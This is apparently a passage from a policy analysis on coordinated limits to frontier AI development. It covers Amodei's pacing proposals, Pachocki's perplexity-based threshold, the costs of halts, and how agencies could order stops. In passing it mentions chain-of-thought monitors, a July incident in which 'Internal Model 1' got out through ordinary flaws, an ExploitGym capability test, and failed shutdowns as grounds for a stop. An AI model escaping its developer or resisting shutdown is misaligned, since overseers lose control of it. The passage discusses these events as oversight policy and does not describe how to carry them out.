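A pause by one developer lets its competitors catch up, so several people have proposed that developers stop at the same point. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry must improve its models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. He wanted democratic governments and companies to set the pace together, and the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

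Amodei is more specific in his November essay, where he proposes blocking the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability levels unless their safety has improved to match. He prefers this to a cap on computing power. A qualified government agency would set the levels. He does not suggest any values, so it is impossible to say which current models would be affected.

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called on 6 September for voluntary slowdowns until developers share safety standards, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November, he proposed that developers commit to a common limit and agree on what they must achieve before any of them exceeds it. One possible condition is a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought. Reuters' *OpenAI backs common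 AI development limits with ‘perplexity’ as key safety metric* reports that Altman supported the idea the same day.

The limit would be based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. OpenAI publishes the logarithm of perplexity, and lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. When a later model reached about 0.76, it began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, which nobody had predicted from the score. Pachocki expects further abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be.

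Pachocki has not proposed a first limit, but suppose developers agreed to stop at 0.70. A company whose model was approaching that score would have to end pretraining and wait until researchers had found a better way to monitor models. Such a rule is appealing because nobody has to guess which dangerous ability comes next.

A limit on perplexity alone would have missed much of the progress of the past few years. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, have similar scores. The progress between them came almost entirely from post-training and step-by-step reasoning, and companies could have made all of it without approaching the limit. He still considers the measure highly useful as one of several, and Pachocki also wants to combine it with others.

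Another difficulty, according to Pachocki, is that a small improvement in the score may bring a large jump in ability as models approach the lowest possible score. That floor is above zero because some text is inherently unpredictable, and nobody knows where it is. A safety margin that is adequate at 0.76 could therefore be too thin at 0.70.

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief shares the concern that developers' scores are not directly comparable. An outside body could score every model on the same secret text, but this would require more cooperation than developers have shown so far.

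Competition law is a further obstacle, because companies that agree to slow down together are agreeing to restrict what they offer customers. TechSpot reports that Altman's support for Amodei's September essay has already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. The companies would face less legal risk if Congress set the limit or expressly allowed them to agree on one.

A common limit would not have prevented the July attack unless it had been very low, because Internal Model 1 was comparable in scale to a model that OpenAI was already giving to partners, and it got out through ordinary flaws. Common limits are better suited to the danger that AI will speed up its own development. Pachocki thinks that AI could produce an "avalanche" of improvements in pretraining as early as 2027, and that monitoring is unlikely to keep up.

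An agreement between countries would be even harder. The American government would have to know where China's advanced chips are and whether anyone is using them for a forbidden training run, and China would want the same information about American data centres. The Sanders and Casar bill calls for international agreements to prevent superintelligence from being developed abroad, but a treaty that both sides could verify would probably take years.

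### What would a halt cost?

The most common objection to a halt is that it helps rivals abroad. Amodei wants development to slow but rejects a complete halt, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He estimates that American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Anthropic made up none of the time lost to its six-week delay, the delay would use up 12 to 23 per cent of a lead that size, and more of a smaller one. A ban lasting several years would eliminate the lead unless other countries stopped too.

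Most of the halts that might have prevented the July attack would have been much shorter. If OpenAI had stopped ExploitGym on 27 June to trace the message board for two weeks, it would have delayed only that test, and a Chinese developer would probably have gained little. The objection is therefore weak against an order to stop one test or run until the developer has repaired a fault, though it is strong against a general halt.

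Domestic rivals are a more immediate worry for a company that stops alone. Google released four frontier models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November, Freedom Bunker reports. Amodei acknowledges "costly delays" from holding back models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Investors did not seem alarmed, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day it announced the later pretraining date. But one day's price is poor evidence, particularly for a company that had gone public less than two weeks earlier. A law that bound every American developer would at least spread the cost of delay among them.

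A halt can also interrupt the work that makes AI safer. OpenAI's September pause covered testing as well as training, so for a time its researchers could not study how its best models behave with tools. Those models may also be the best at finding flaws in the company's defences. Exempting safety work would reduce this disruption, but the exemption would have to be narrow, because ExploitGym was itself a capability test. An order could allow tests only on a network with no outside connection. When the Commerce Department eased its June restrictions on Mythos 5, it started with trusted partners, which suggests that officials can restore the most valuable uses first.

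Critics such as Brivael Le Pogam expect large companies to shape the rules and shut out small ones. Anthropic's June framework partly addresses this objection by covering only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A start-up with 30 employees would not need permission. A common limit could help smaller companies, because they could keep improving while the leaders waited. The risk of favouritism is greater with a licence to develop, because a new competitor that grew large enough to be covered would have to satisfy a department with long relationships with OpenAI and Google.

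Officials might also lack the knowledge to use the power well. The main dispute in the Senate talks was over who would run the safety tests, and Klobuchar insisted on a role for government experts. A judge would probably know even less about reinforcement learning than an agency. Anthropic's draft addresses this by having specialists make the first finding, but the company they assess could pay them. An agency needs less expertise if the law lists events that justify a stop, such as unauthorised internet access or a failed shutdown. It would still need experts to decide when the work was safe to resume.

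However, an agency that waited until it fully understood a model might find that the developer had already replaced it. Amodei observed in June, though, that governments often move slowly for good reasons, because they have grave powers and should not use them too hastily.

The danger of arbitrary use is already real. In June the government restricted two of Anthropic's models without explaining its security concern in the letter. Mowshowitz recounts in *AI #173* that officials had called Amodei about the jailbreak and complained that he did not take it seriously enough, while he tried to explain why he saw no need to shut the model down. A government with a general power to stop training could use it against a company that had criticised the president, or spare one that had supported him. Casar replied to Amodei's November essay that "Laws are better" than blog posts, as quoted in Common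 Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, but this is true only if the laws also restrain the officials who enforce them.

Requiring written reasons and a short time limit would make the power to halt training harder to abuse. Under the workplace safety law, a court order issued without hearing from the employer lasts at most five days. An AI law could let an agency stop a run for the same period and require a judge's approval for anything longer, so the agency would have to investigate quickly. A five-day order issued on 27 June would have expired on 2 July, two days before OpenAI opened a security incident. The judge would have extended it only if officials had by then found something that OpenAI's leaders had missed.
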